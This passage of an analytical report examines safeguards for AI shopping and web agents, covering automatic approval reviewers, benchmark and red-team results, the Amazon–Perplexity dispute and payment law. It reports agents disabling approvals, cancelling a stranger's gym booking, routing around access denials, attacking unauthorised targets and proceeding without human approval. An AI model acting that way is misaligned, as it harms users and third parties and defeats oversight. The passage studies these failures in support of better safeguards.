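| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 1,053 | Missed 11% |
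| Deliberately ambiguous requests in an outside test | 128 | Missed 81% |

The 17% figure is the most informative for everyday use because it comes from actions Claude actually attempted. With only 52 cases, however, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 81% figure comes from Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which reports on a test built from unclear requests about running software systems. That test doesn't represent typical use, but it shows how badly the reviewer can perform when the user's wishes are unclear.

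Anthropic found the same weakness in most of the misses it examined, where the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up" some proposed code doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The equivalent mistake with a web agent would be to treat "sort out my trip" as permission to buy a non-refundable ticket. OpenAI also found that its own reviewer, Auto-review, did slightly worse when it was unclear what the user had authorised. That test used 30 invented cases for each kind of risk, including spending money without sufficient approval.

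Developers can make a reviewer stricter, but it will then block more harmless actions. Anthropic's fast filter alone missed 6.6% of the 52 overreaching actions and blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the slower check cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The combination suits a programmer whose agent takes hundreds of small steps. For purchases, the fast filter alone might be better, because few people would mind an unnecessary question about one purchase in twelve.

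Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later attacked the reviewer with invented cases, and Anthropic responded by giving the reviewer more information about what it was protecting. The share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the test used attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, so the improvement was not limited to examples the reviewer had been shown.

Anthropic commissioned another test from Trajectory Labs that is closer to web agents because it gave coding agents a browser. The attacks attempted harms such as financial fraud and data theft. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of them succeeded with full access and no review, and 5.83% succeeded with OpenAI's Auto-review. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with automatic review, but only 0.09% had succeeded without it, so the result is mostly due to the models themselves. The test did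 not include the safeguards built into either company's browser products, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

In the study with paid testers, automatic review blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Using both would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the software let through. That is about 5%, which is lower than their rate for dangerous commands overall.

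Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Who decides when to ask

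The six-agency guidance says that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Anthropic increasingly leaves much of this decision to software. It made automatic review the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans in August 2026, and announced the same default for most of its Claude apps in October.

The two positions are closer than they look. A separate check, rather than Claude itself, approves Claude's actions under rules that Anthropic's engineers wrote and that organisations can extend. This check is meant never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. In Chrome, Anthropic also keeps a fixed list of actions that always need the user's permission, and bans purchases outright. For the most serious actions, its browser agent does roughly what the agencies recommend.

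They differ over actions such as sending an email, where a reviewer model judges whether the message is safe and whether the user wanted it sent. The agencies' concern applies here because a model is still interpreting the rules. Even if the reviewer is a different model from the agent, it can misread a vague request in the same way, and its most common mistake is misjudging whether the user consented.

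Anthropic argues for accepting this mainly because the alternative works badly in practice. People who face constant approval requests stop reading them or turn them off, and then nothing checks the agent. One customer, Gusto, adopted automatic review because its engineers were getting so tired of requests that they had started to bypass the checks. Anthropic also says that teams using automatic review produce about 25% more code changes. That is a commercial argument, and the teams that chose automatic review may already have been more productive.

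Anthropic described its software's 17% miss rate as arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually reads every request, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Its evidence also concerns a different practice from the one the agencies recommend. Claude Code asked about routine commands all day, while the agencies want a person to approve only high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions. The 13.6% figure is strong evidence against asking constantly but weaker evidence against asking once, before a payment. The main reason to doubt that asking less often would work much better is that testers caught only 17% even early in their sessions, when they had seen fewer requests.

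A randomised trial with web agents could settle much of this. One group of users would decide whether to approve each payment and disclosure on a fixed list, a second would have automatic review, and a third would have both. The researchers would plant problems that real users might face, such as a wrong date, an unfamiliar payee or a form asking for more personal data than the task needs. They would count how many problems each group caught and how often it stopped a legitimate purchase. Participants would need some of their own money at stake, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI should run the trial.

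If the agent always asks, users in the trial would have to catch about 89% of the planted problems to match Anthropic's reviewer on dangerous commands. A rate near that would support the agencies' fixed list for payments. If users caught closer to 17% even when requests were rare, a confirmation would be a poor substitute for a spending cap, no matter who decided when to ask. The trial should include attacks written to fool both the reviewer and the agent, because criminals will start writing them once automatic review is common.

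## Whether agents stay within the authority they are given

Supporters of the three positions also disagree about how far users can trust an agent that nobody is attacking. If agents reliably stayed within what their users authorised, spending caps and confirmations would mainly protect against outsiders. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra exceeds its authority much less often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but its remaining faults are mostly unauthorised spending and data sharing.

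### Purchases nobody approved

OpenAI tested its confirmation policy in simulated workplaces, where agents could overstep in several ways besides making unauthorised purchases. The tasks involved email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. Each could be completed safely, but OpenAI made them difficult on purpose. For instance, an agent asked to renew a team's software subscription might find two plans with similar names and pay for the wrong one.

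Without the policy, only a model's training determined when it would stop and ask. Users get the policy by default. Each cell in the table shows the rate without the policy, then the rate with it.

| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Any** | 19.7% → 7.2% | 13.5% → 5.7% | 18.8% → 8.0% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| **Unauthorised transaction** | 33.5% → 5.3% | 24.6% → 4.6% | 38.0% → 7.4% | 6.8% → 4.3% |
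| **Data leak** | 15.4% → 8.5% | 9.6% → 4.6% | 14.1% → 8.8% | 4.3% → 4.5% |
| **Unauthorised message to an outsider** | 15.6% → 7.3% | 10.6% → 6.6% | 12.9% → 8.4% | 1.7% → 1.4% |

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra "significantly less likely" than Sol to take harmful actions such as unauthorised transactions. That is clearly true without the policy, but the gap is much smaller with the policy in place, as it is when people use the product. With the policy, the older Terra did almost as well as Astra on transactions (4.6% against 4.3%). For purchases, Sol with the policy did almost as well as Astra without it (7.4% against 6.8%). Astra's advantage is much clearer for messages to outsiders, and it took no destructive actions, such as deleting files, with or without the policy.

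These rates are hard to apply to ordinary use. The rate for transactions is higher than the overall rate, so OpenAI must have calculated it from only some of the tasks, presumably those where the agent could spend money. In its account of the tests, OpenAI does not say how many tasks there were or how it graded them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the gap between 4.3% and 4.6% is more than chance.

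Another of OpenAI's tests suggests that serious overreach is much rarer in everyday work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to agents and had Astra redo the last step of each, while another model simulated the results of its actions. A monitoring model flagged Astra's behaviour in 34 tasks, or about one in 1,600, as something a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. Sol received 73 such flags. Less serious flags were common for both models (13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol), but these can be for something as minor as overstating confidence.

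In one of the serious cases, an employee asked for a helper that would run every hour, fix failing code checks, and merge the results once certain conditions were met. Astra gave the helper every action available in the connected chat, code and task systems, turned off approvals for individual actions, and started it. The employee had not asked for that much access or for approvals to be turned off. A product that relies on confirmations therefore has to prevent the agent from changing the approval settings on its own, as Claude in Chrome tries to do by requiring the user's permission for such changes.

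### Reaching for a more powerful tool

Agents can also overstep by using more access than a task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven agents on 544 tasks in a simulation with no attacker. Six of them used more access than they needed in more than 30% of cases, a finding that Parkinson and colleagues cite in their paper on elastic least privilege.

Each task came with six tools, any of which could complete it. Three had limited powers, and the other three had wider access, changed more than necessary or bypassed a safeguard. In one task, the agent had to record an employee's new manager. It could use the normal personnel system, which checked the change and notified people, or write directly to the employee database and skip the checks.

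Yang and colleagues also made the limited tools fail at first with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The agent had up to five turns. They counted it as a fault if the agent used a powerful tool before trying every limited one.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so most often, in 64.9% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. In the category that includes finance and online shopping, the rate was zero for Claude and 9.2% for GPT-5.2. All of these models are older than Astra.

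Tool errors account for most of the over-privileged choices. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 tasks, compared with 13 tasks after trying one limited tool and 35 after trying two. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the benchmark in October on eight models. For two small Qwen models, they also ran a version in which every tool worked the first time, and the rates of over-privileged choices fell from 56.6% to 8.1% and from 63.4% to 6.1%. The "six of eleven" finding therefore describes what agents do when their tools fail, and probably overstates how often they choose over-privileged tools when their tools work.

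In another respect, the benchmark understates the problem, because it doesn't count an agent that tries all three limited tools once and then turns to a powerful one, even though retrying any limited tool would have worked. Parkinson and colleagues counted these cases too. They also tested a remedy, in which they labelled each tool by how much power it had (for example, "administer, cost 9/10") and told the agent to prefer the least powerful tool and retry before moving up.

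| Model | Powerful tool used too early | Powerful tool used at any point | The same, with labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 2.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 62.9% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 39.3% |

Kimi ended up using a powerful tool in almost nine tasks out of ten, though it looks fairly careful in the first column. Together, the labels and the instruction helped every model in the table, but three models still used a powerful tool in well over a third of tasks. The labels alone mostly delayed the choice of a powerful tool. In one task with labels but no instruction, Qwen3.5 tried all three limited tools, got an error from each, and then used the same powerful tool it had chosen without the labels.

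Claude's rates were low, but it finished only 19.9% of the tasks, because it usually tried each limited tool once, reported the errors and stopped. When the task is a payment, most users would probably prefer that to an agent that finds another way to pay.

Each model's rate also depends on the set-up. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 55.9% in the original study and 12.9% in the rerun, where it often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist.

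Ordinary safety training doesn't seem to stop agents from choosing more powerful tools than they need. When Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to refuse harmful requests, its refusal rate rose from 21.6% to 85.8%, but its rate of choosing overly powerful tools also rose, from 50.4% to 60.7%. An agent that has learned not to help a fraudster can still charge a saved card when a gift balance would do. Training specifically for least privilege, which means using no more access than a task needs, worked better. It cut Qwen3-8B's rate of choosing overly powerful tools from 64.9% to 27.0%.

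A web agent rarely gets a list of six clearly described tools, so these rates don't carry over directly. But websites often fail. If a guest checkout stops responding while the agent is booking the flight to Lisbon, the agent might complete the booking by signing in to the user's airline account and paying with the card stored there, even though she never mentioned either. A restricted payment token would prevent this only if the agent had no other way to pay.

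OpenAI found a similar tendency when it tested how models respond to a refusal, such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a workaround in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the wider safeguards that might have stopped the agent. Even so, Astra's rate is high for an agent that will regularly encounter sign-in pages and declined cards.

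### Agents that work for weeks

OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, move from one task to the next in the same setting, but what the user allowed for one task may not apply to another.

OpenAI first tested whether dots notice a change partway through a task, such as the user withdrawing a permission. They behaved correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which permissions changed. That is a good result, but the test was small enough that an agent that ignored one in ten permission changes would still pass all 17 cases about a sixth of the time.

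The agents did less well over a series of tasks. OpenAI gave a dot one task, then five or ten related ones, then a final task, and often changed the dot's permissions without telling it. The dot had to work out the new limits from records, earlier decisions and common sense. It never caused serious harm, but it went moderately beyond its task in 8.6% of cases when there were five tasks in between and 19.7% when there were ten. Typical faults were editing a shared document or carrying information from one task into an unrelated one.

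When an agent carries information from one task to another, this matters more for personal data than for payments. An agent that has booked a user's flight to Lisbon and is later asked to find a plumber might tell the plumber that the house will be empty that week. A spending cap would not prevent this, and the agent might not recognise that the message needs approval. Users can reduce the risk by starting a new session for each unrelated task, although an agent that retains nothing between tasks is less useful.

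### Agents that trade with each other

Researchers have also let agents buy and sell. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market where agents for invented customers and agents for invented businesses search, ask questions, negotiate and complete transactions. Since no real money is involved, researchers can test manipulation that would be unethical to try on real shoppers. They can also compare what the agents achieve with an ideal result. The code is public, so others can run their own experiments.

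Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a December 2025 experiment in which AI agents traded real goods for the company's employees. Claude interviewed the employees about what they would like to buy and which of their belongings they would sell, and each person's agent had $100 to spend. The agents advertised the goods and haggled over them, and the employees then exchanged the items in person. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each, for items ranging from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls. Participants were enthusiastic, and some said they would pay for such a service.

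The employees set some limits in an opening interview, which covered the lowest prices they would accept and how they wanted the agent to negotiate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. Each agent had only $100 to spend, so it couldn't waste a large sum, but it could still sell a possession for too little.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market with different models. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic ran a pilot called Project Deal where AI agents represented employees* (2026) reports that people with more advanced models got objectively better deals, and that those who did worse didn't seem to notice. Their agents may have followed their instructions, and a price limit wouldn't have helped them. If a user allows up to $60 for a lamp and her agent pays $60 when a better negotiator would have paid $40, she loses $20 without the agent breaking any rule.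 The traveller whose agent picks a $300 fare over a $180 one is in the same position.

Asking the user for confirmation wouldn't help much if she can't tell that the price is poor. The participants in the experiment were colleagues trading second-hand goods, so it is weak evidence about how agents would do against professional sellers. A shop that deals with thousands of agents can learn which arguments work on them and has more reason to try than a colleague selling a snowboard.

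### The gym booking

The clearest public case of a personal agent exceeding its instructions comes from Australia, and it prompted the official advice to individuals in August 2026. A man named Andrew, who works in the AI industry, asked his agent, OpenClaw running on Anthropic's Claude, to book him into a popular morning class at his gym.

The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* recounts the incident as reported by ABC News. The agent told Andrew it had found a way to book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. He then asked whether it could move him to the top of the waiting list for another class, where he was fourth. The agent cancelled the place of the person at the top, which moved him up to third. It said it had been testing whether the booking system checked who was cancelling a reservation, which the system did not do. When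 Andrew told the agent to undo the cancellation, it replied, "I can't add them back", according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*. He then had it write to the software's supplier about the flaw.

(IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* has Andrew taking first place himself, but the agent's own message, as Engadget quotes it, puts him third.)

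The Australian Signals Directorate treats the case as specification gaming, since the agent achieved what the user asked for in a way he hadn't approved. Andrew's request left some room for this, because he asked whether the agent could move him up and it treated the question as permission to try. Engadget doubts that he could have been much more careful, because few people would think to tell an agent not to hack anything while booking a class. That seems fair for the first request, but less so for the second, since he had just learned that the agent would get around the gym's rules.

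No payment was involved, so a spending cap would not have helped. Requiring confirmation might have helped, since cancelling someone's place is hard to reverse, but only if something outside the model had enforced it. The agent's message refers to the booking system's API, which programs use to communicate with the system. A rule that pauses the agent before it presses certain buttons on a web page wouldn't cover requests sent through the API. The surest protection would have been for the gym's system to check that a cancellation came from the person who held the place.

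Payment systems already make checks of this kind, so an agent normally can't charge a stranger's card just because a shop failed to ask whose it was. The gym case is therefore weak evidence about whether agents will steal from other people. It is better evidence about whether they will spend a user's own money without permission, because an agent with the user's saved card doesn't need to find a flaw. If the agent bought something the user hadn't asked for, the bank would see a valid card and a familiar customer, and would have no reason to refuse the purchase.

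We also can't judge from this case how often such things happen, because it is a single incident known from one news report. It involved software that users set up themselves and often give wide access. OpenClaw's deletion of an inbox was similar, and Engadget reports that the agent carried on after its owner had repeatedly told it to stop. Neither case involved a payment or the browser agents that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell, which have stricter rules about asking for approval.

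### Test agents and real systems

The most serious overreach has come from models in testing, which differ from consumer products. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while working on very difficult problems from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Their task was to break into a target, but Hugging Face was not that target. Shopping agents are not assigned to hack anything, so the incident is poor evidence of what they would do with a credit card.

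It fits the pattern in the tool study, where agents overstepped mainly after their first approach failed. OpenAI later built a version of the test with a forbidden shortcut near each problem. Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result doesn't prove Astra will respect every boundary, since the test covers only two planted targets.

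The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra sometimes exceeded its authority in simulated hacking problems where an internet connection appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra sometimes suspected that the environment was simulated, so it might behave differently with real targets. Still, the comparison suggests that clear limits in the instructions help but won't always hold.

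Astra asked the user for permission in 81% of these runs, but it sometimes went ahead (27%) after receiving only automated replies. In some of those cases, its reasoning shows that it knew no person had answered. Measuring only how often an agent asks would not show whether it waits for approval. Payments should therefore require an approval that the agent can't supply itself, such as the user's fingerprint on a trusted screen.

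## Who may set the limits and who bears the loss

Even if a user approves a purchase on a trusted screen, the shop may refuse to deal with agents, and her bank may refuse a refund if the agent buys the wrong thing. The agent may also pass on other people's information without their consent. Other people and companies have rights over the websites, payments and data involved, but the three positions mostly treat access as the user's choice.

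### Amazon's objection to Comet

The main legal fight over websites' limits on agents is between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop on Amazon in users' accounts. The dispute began in November 2024. Kaba (2025), writing as Amazon's lawyer in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, says Perplexity was then placing customers' orders through a few of its own Amazon accounts, which risked making returns difficult. Perplexity agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon found Comet's agent working in customers' own accounts while identifying itself as Google Chrome. Amazon blocked the agent, and Kaba says that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly disguised the agent after the block.

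Amazon wants agents to identify themselves in the user-agent string, the line of text sent to a website that names the software making the request, so that it can decide whether to allow them. Its terms also limit agents to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026). An agent that obeyed both rules could compare prices but couldn't sign in to place an order. The terms therefore impose something close to the strict position on all Amazon customers, including those who would accept the risk.

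In a public statement, Amazon said shopping agents, like food delivery apps, should operate openly and respect a business's decision about whether to take part. Kaba added that researchers had shown Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection, and that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. He also argued that Comet shops badly, because it may miss the best price and doesn't let customers add an item to a delivery already on its way.

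Perplexity argues that a user's agent has the user's rights. In court, it compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and card number at checkout without the shop's consent. It also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising, because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see the ads, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

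Both companies have money at stake, since Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025 and Perplexity's product is worth less if shops can exclude it. Amazon's comparison with delivery apps is imperfect, because those apps take orders from the public under their own names, while Comet works in an account the customer already has. A personal assistant who signs in for an employer is a closer match, and shops seldom know or care when that happens. But a shop can reasonably care more when one company's software acts for thousands of customers, especially if the same malicious page could fool every copy.

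### What "access" means in the hacking law

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. It could draw on a 2016 precedent from a case between Facebook and Power Ventures. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit appeals court held in that case that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have permitted it by sharing their passwords.

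District Judge Maxine Chesney agreed with Amazon in March 2026, though she had called it a close decision. She found strong evidence that Comet entered Amazon accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's, and barred Perplexity from using agents in those accounts while the case continued. She also told Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit paused her order about a week later, before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). It lifted the order on 4 August.

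The appeals court's reasoning depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Judge Smith (2026) explained in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the Comet browser runs on the user's own computer. When the user asks the agent to find something, it takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The agent couldn't be the one accessing Amazon's computers either, because the law covers people and companies, and Smith considered the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". By this reasoning, the user was the one accessing them, and the user had an account and was entitled to use it.

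Smith distinguished the Power Ventures case because the judges there had assumed, without examining the point, that the company accessed Facebook's computers. He also worried that under Amazon's reading, customers who asked Perplexity to buy batteries might be guilty of helping it hack Amazon.

The court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak too. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon's. The court was weighing harm to Amazon, whereas a hijacked agent is most likely to harm its user, so the finding doesn't contradict the evidence that prompt injection works.

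Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the hacking law applies to such agents. But the ruling is narrow. Smith wrote that the court was not creating a new legal regime for agents. He left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its agent's actions in other ways, and how the law would apply if a company controlled its agent more directly. OpenAI's cloud browser runs on a remote computer that connects to websites itself, so the argument that worked for Comet might not protect it as well.

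### From hacking law to contract

Smith noted in a footnote that the ruling does not stop Amazon from regulating access through the terms its customers accept. Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

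Around the same time, Amazon blocked Muse, a new agent from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse keeps the credentials in secure storage and can use them without seeing them. OpenAI says much the same of its sign-in form. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violates the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". If the agent breaks that agreement, the customer is in breach, and Amazon could in principle act against her account as well as the agent.

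As of December 2026, no court had made a final ruling on whether Amazon may block Comet. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, the judge dismissed parts of the amended suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

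Civil liberties groups such as the Knight First Amendment Institute had urged the appeals court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws (*Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*). Their objection doesn't settle whether a shop may exclude agents by contract. Airlines also have an interest in the answer, and their US trade association filed a brief in the appeal. An airline with terms like Amazon's could block the traveller's agent partway through the Lisbon booking, even if she had approved every step. Payment protocols such as AP2 mostly avoid this problem, because agents can use them to pay only merchants that have joined.

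### Lending an agent the card

If an agent buys the wrong thing, the user may want her money back. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers debit cards and electronic payments from bank accounts. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of noticing normally loses no more than $50 to unauthorised transfers. If she waits longer, she can lose up to $500, and she may lose more if an unauthorised transfer appears on her statement and she doesn't report it within 60 days.

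The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts "without actual authority" and that brings her no benefit. Payments by someone she gave her card or login to do not count as unauthorised unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make them. According to the official commentary on Regulation E, which implements the Act, a customer who lends her card to a relative or colleague is liable for the full amount even if the borrower spends more than she allowed.

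The Act refers to persons, so it fits AI agents awkwardly. A bank might argue that the agent is only a tool, so the customer made the payment herself. Or it might argue that the company running the agent is the person to whom she gave access. She would probably bear the loss under either argument. Smith limited his opinion to the hacking laws, but a bank could borrow his reasoning. A ruling that helps people send agents to shops might then be used against them when they ask for a refund.

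The rules give more protection to victims of fraud. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorised if a thief used fraud to get the customer's card or login from her. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the regulator responsible for these rules, has applied this to customers whom a caller tricked into revealing a password. In a prompt injection, though, the thief may never obtain the password, because he can use an agent that already has access. This is another case of a confused deputy, and the rules don't clearly cover it.

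Suppose the traveller pays for her flight to Lisbon with a debit card and has told the agent to spend no more than $300:

| What went wrong | Her argument | The bank's argument | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The agent misread the request** and bought a $300 ticket for the wrong week | It didn't do what she asked | She gave it access, and it paid a real airline an amount she allowed | She bears the loss unless the airline refunds her |
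| **A hostile page manipulated the agent** into paying $300 to a thief | The thief caused the payment and never had her authority | The agent made the payment with access she gave it | Unsettled |
| **The agent exceeded its mandate** and paid $900 with a saved card | She authorised only $300 | A customer who lends her card is liable if the borrower overspends | She probably bears the loss |

If the ticket is for the wrong week, she is better off asking the airline than the bank. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed their actions, so her purchase is probably binding. But US transport rules require airlines to offer either a free 24-hour hold or free cancellation within 24 hours on tickets booked directly with them at least a week before departure, so she may be able to cancel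 if she notices the mistake within a day.

In the hostile-page case, the bank has to prove that the transfer was authorised. That helps the customer, but the bank's records would show a correct login from a familiar customer. A signed payment mandate would give both sides clearer evidence. It would support the customer's version of events if the agent paid a company the mandate didn't name, but would support the bank if the agent paid the named airline $300 for a useless ticket.

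The $900 payment is a harder case than the table suggests if the bank had agreed to enforce the $300 limit. She could then argue that the bank already knew the agent had no authority to spend more, or that the bank made an error. The commentary was written for cases involving relatives and colleagues, and it doesn't address a limit that software reports to the bank in advance. If courts accepted her argument, mandates would protect users legally as well as technically. A limit that she only typed into the agent's instructions would protect her much less, because the bank never saw it.

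Credit cards come under a different law, the Truth in Lending Act, which caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. Use counts as unauthorised only if the person using the card lacked "actual, implied, or apparent authority". An agent whose owner has given it her card looks authorised to almost everyone it deals with, so this test may be no easier for her to meet. She has a stronger right to dispute the charge if the seller never delivers what it sold. That helps if the agent paid a fake airline, but not if it bought a genuine ticket for the wrong dates.

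She might also try to recover the loss from the agent's provider. Smith left such claims open in Perplexity's case, and they will depend partly on the provider's terms and what it promised the agent could do. Until courts rule on some of these claims, the answers in the table are interpretations of rules that lawmakers wrote for people.

### Approving a payee and an amount in advance

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK rules derived from it, a bank must normally apply strong customer authentication before an online payment goes through. The customer proves her identity with at least two of three things: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as her phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint.

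For online payments, Article 5 of the EU's technical standards also requires the approval to be linked to a particular amount and payee. The customer must see both, and the resulting code must be specific to both and become invalid if either changes. This protects her well against a hijacked agent. If the agent tries to use her approval of a €243 fare to pay somebody else, or to pay €900, the payment should fail.

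The same rule makes unattended purchases difficult. A mandate to pay one named airline up to €300 identifies the payee but gives only a ceiling for the amount. A mandate that lets the agent choose among five airlines fixes neither the payee nor the amount. The user proved her identity, perhaps with two factors, when she signed the mandate, but she didn't approve the payment the agent later made.

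There are several ways to fit advance authority into the rules:

- **Ask again at checkout.** The bank sends the final amount and payee to her phone. This clearly satisfies the rule, but the agent can no longer buy a ticket while she sleeps.
- **Reserve the maximum.** If a customer doesn't yet know the exact price of a card payment, she can approve the amount to be blocked on her card, as hotels often ask guests to do. She might approve a €300 block for a named airline, which then charges €243. This seems the closest match for a mandate with a single seller, though it wasn't designed for one.
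- **Let the merchant start the payment.** The European Banking Authority treats payments that a merchant starts under an earlier agreement, such as a subscription, as outside the requirement, provided the customer authenticated the agreement. It is doubtful whether a purchase that the customer's own agent starts belongs in this group.
- **Use an exemption.** Banks may skip the check on online payments of up to €30, within a limit on how many they allow in a row, and on payments to sellers whom the customer has listed as trusted. The first exemption is too small for most flights, and the second requires her to choose the airline beforehand.

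It is not yet clear which of these will work for agents. In November 2025, the EU's institutions provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation that will replace many of the current rules, so the answer may change before unattended purchases become common.

Whether an advance mandate counts as strong authentication matters to banks because it affects who bears the loss. If a payment was unauthorised, the bank has to refund it by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects the customer of fraud. A customer whose card details were stolen or misused may have to bear up to €50 (£35 in the UK), or the whole loss if she was grossly negligent. But if the bank didn't require strong authentication, she bears nothing unless she acted fraudulently. A bank that accepts an advance mandate and later learns it didn't count as strong authentication could therefore have to cover the losses,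 which gives banks a good reason to insist on asking the customer again.

European law also provides a refund right that fits open-ended mandates well. For eight weeks after an authorised payment made through a merchant, the customer can ask for her money back if she didn't approve an exact amount and the charge was higher than she could reasonably have expected. A user who signed a limit of €300 would struggle to argue that a €290 charge was unexpected, so a loose limit weakens her position here too.

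UK banks must reimburse many customers whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000. Lawmakers wrote these rules with deceived customers in mind, and they don't clearly cover a customer whose agent was deceived instead. It is just as unclear whether giving an agent access to her account could itself amount to gross negligence. A customer who used a product as its maker advised would have a better case than one who had been told not to give it access to her bank account.

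### Whose purposes the agent serves

A refund can't undo the leak of a passport number, so who has to prevent the loss matters more for personal data. In January 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published *Tech Futures: Agentic AI*, which gives its early thinking and is not formal guidance. The report says that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop or use, so an agent's autonomy doesn't excuse them.

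Two of the ICO's concerns closely match problems with web agents. The first is that companies may define an agent's purposes too broadly so that it can handle open-ended tasks. UK and EU law requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use it in incompatible ways. A purpose such as "helping the user" would cover almost anything, including telling a plumber about the user's trip to Lisbon. In OpenAI's tests, its always-on agents carried information from one task into an unrelated one. A narrower purpose for each task would give a regulator grounds to object to this.

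Data protection law includes the rule of data minimisation, which says that an organisation should process only the data it needs. An agent that reads a whole mailbox to find one conference date gets more data than it needs. A mail tool that returned only the organiser's messages would come much closer to following the rule, as would an agent that filled in a passport number only after the user had chosen the airline. The law therefore supports least privilege and, unlike the security agencies' guidance, is legally binding.

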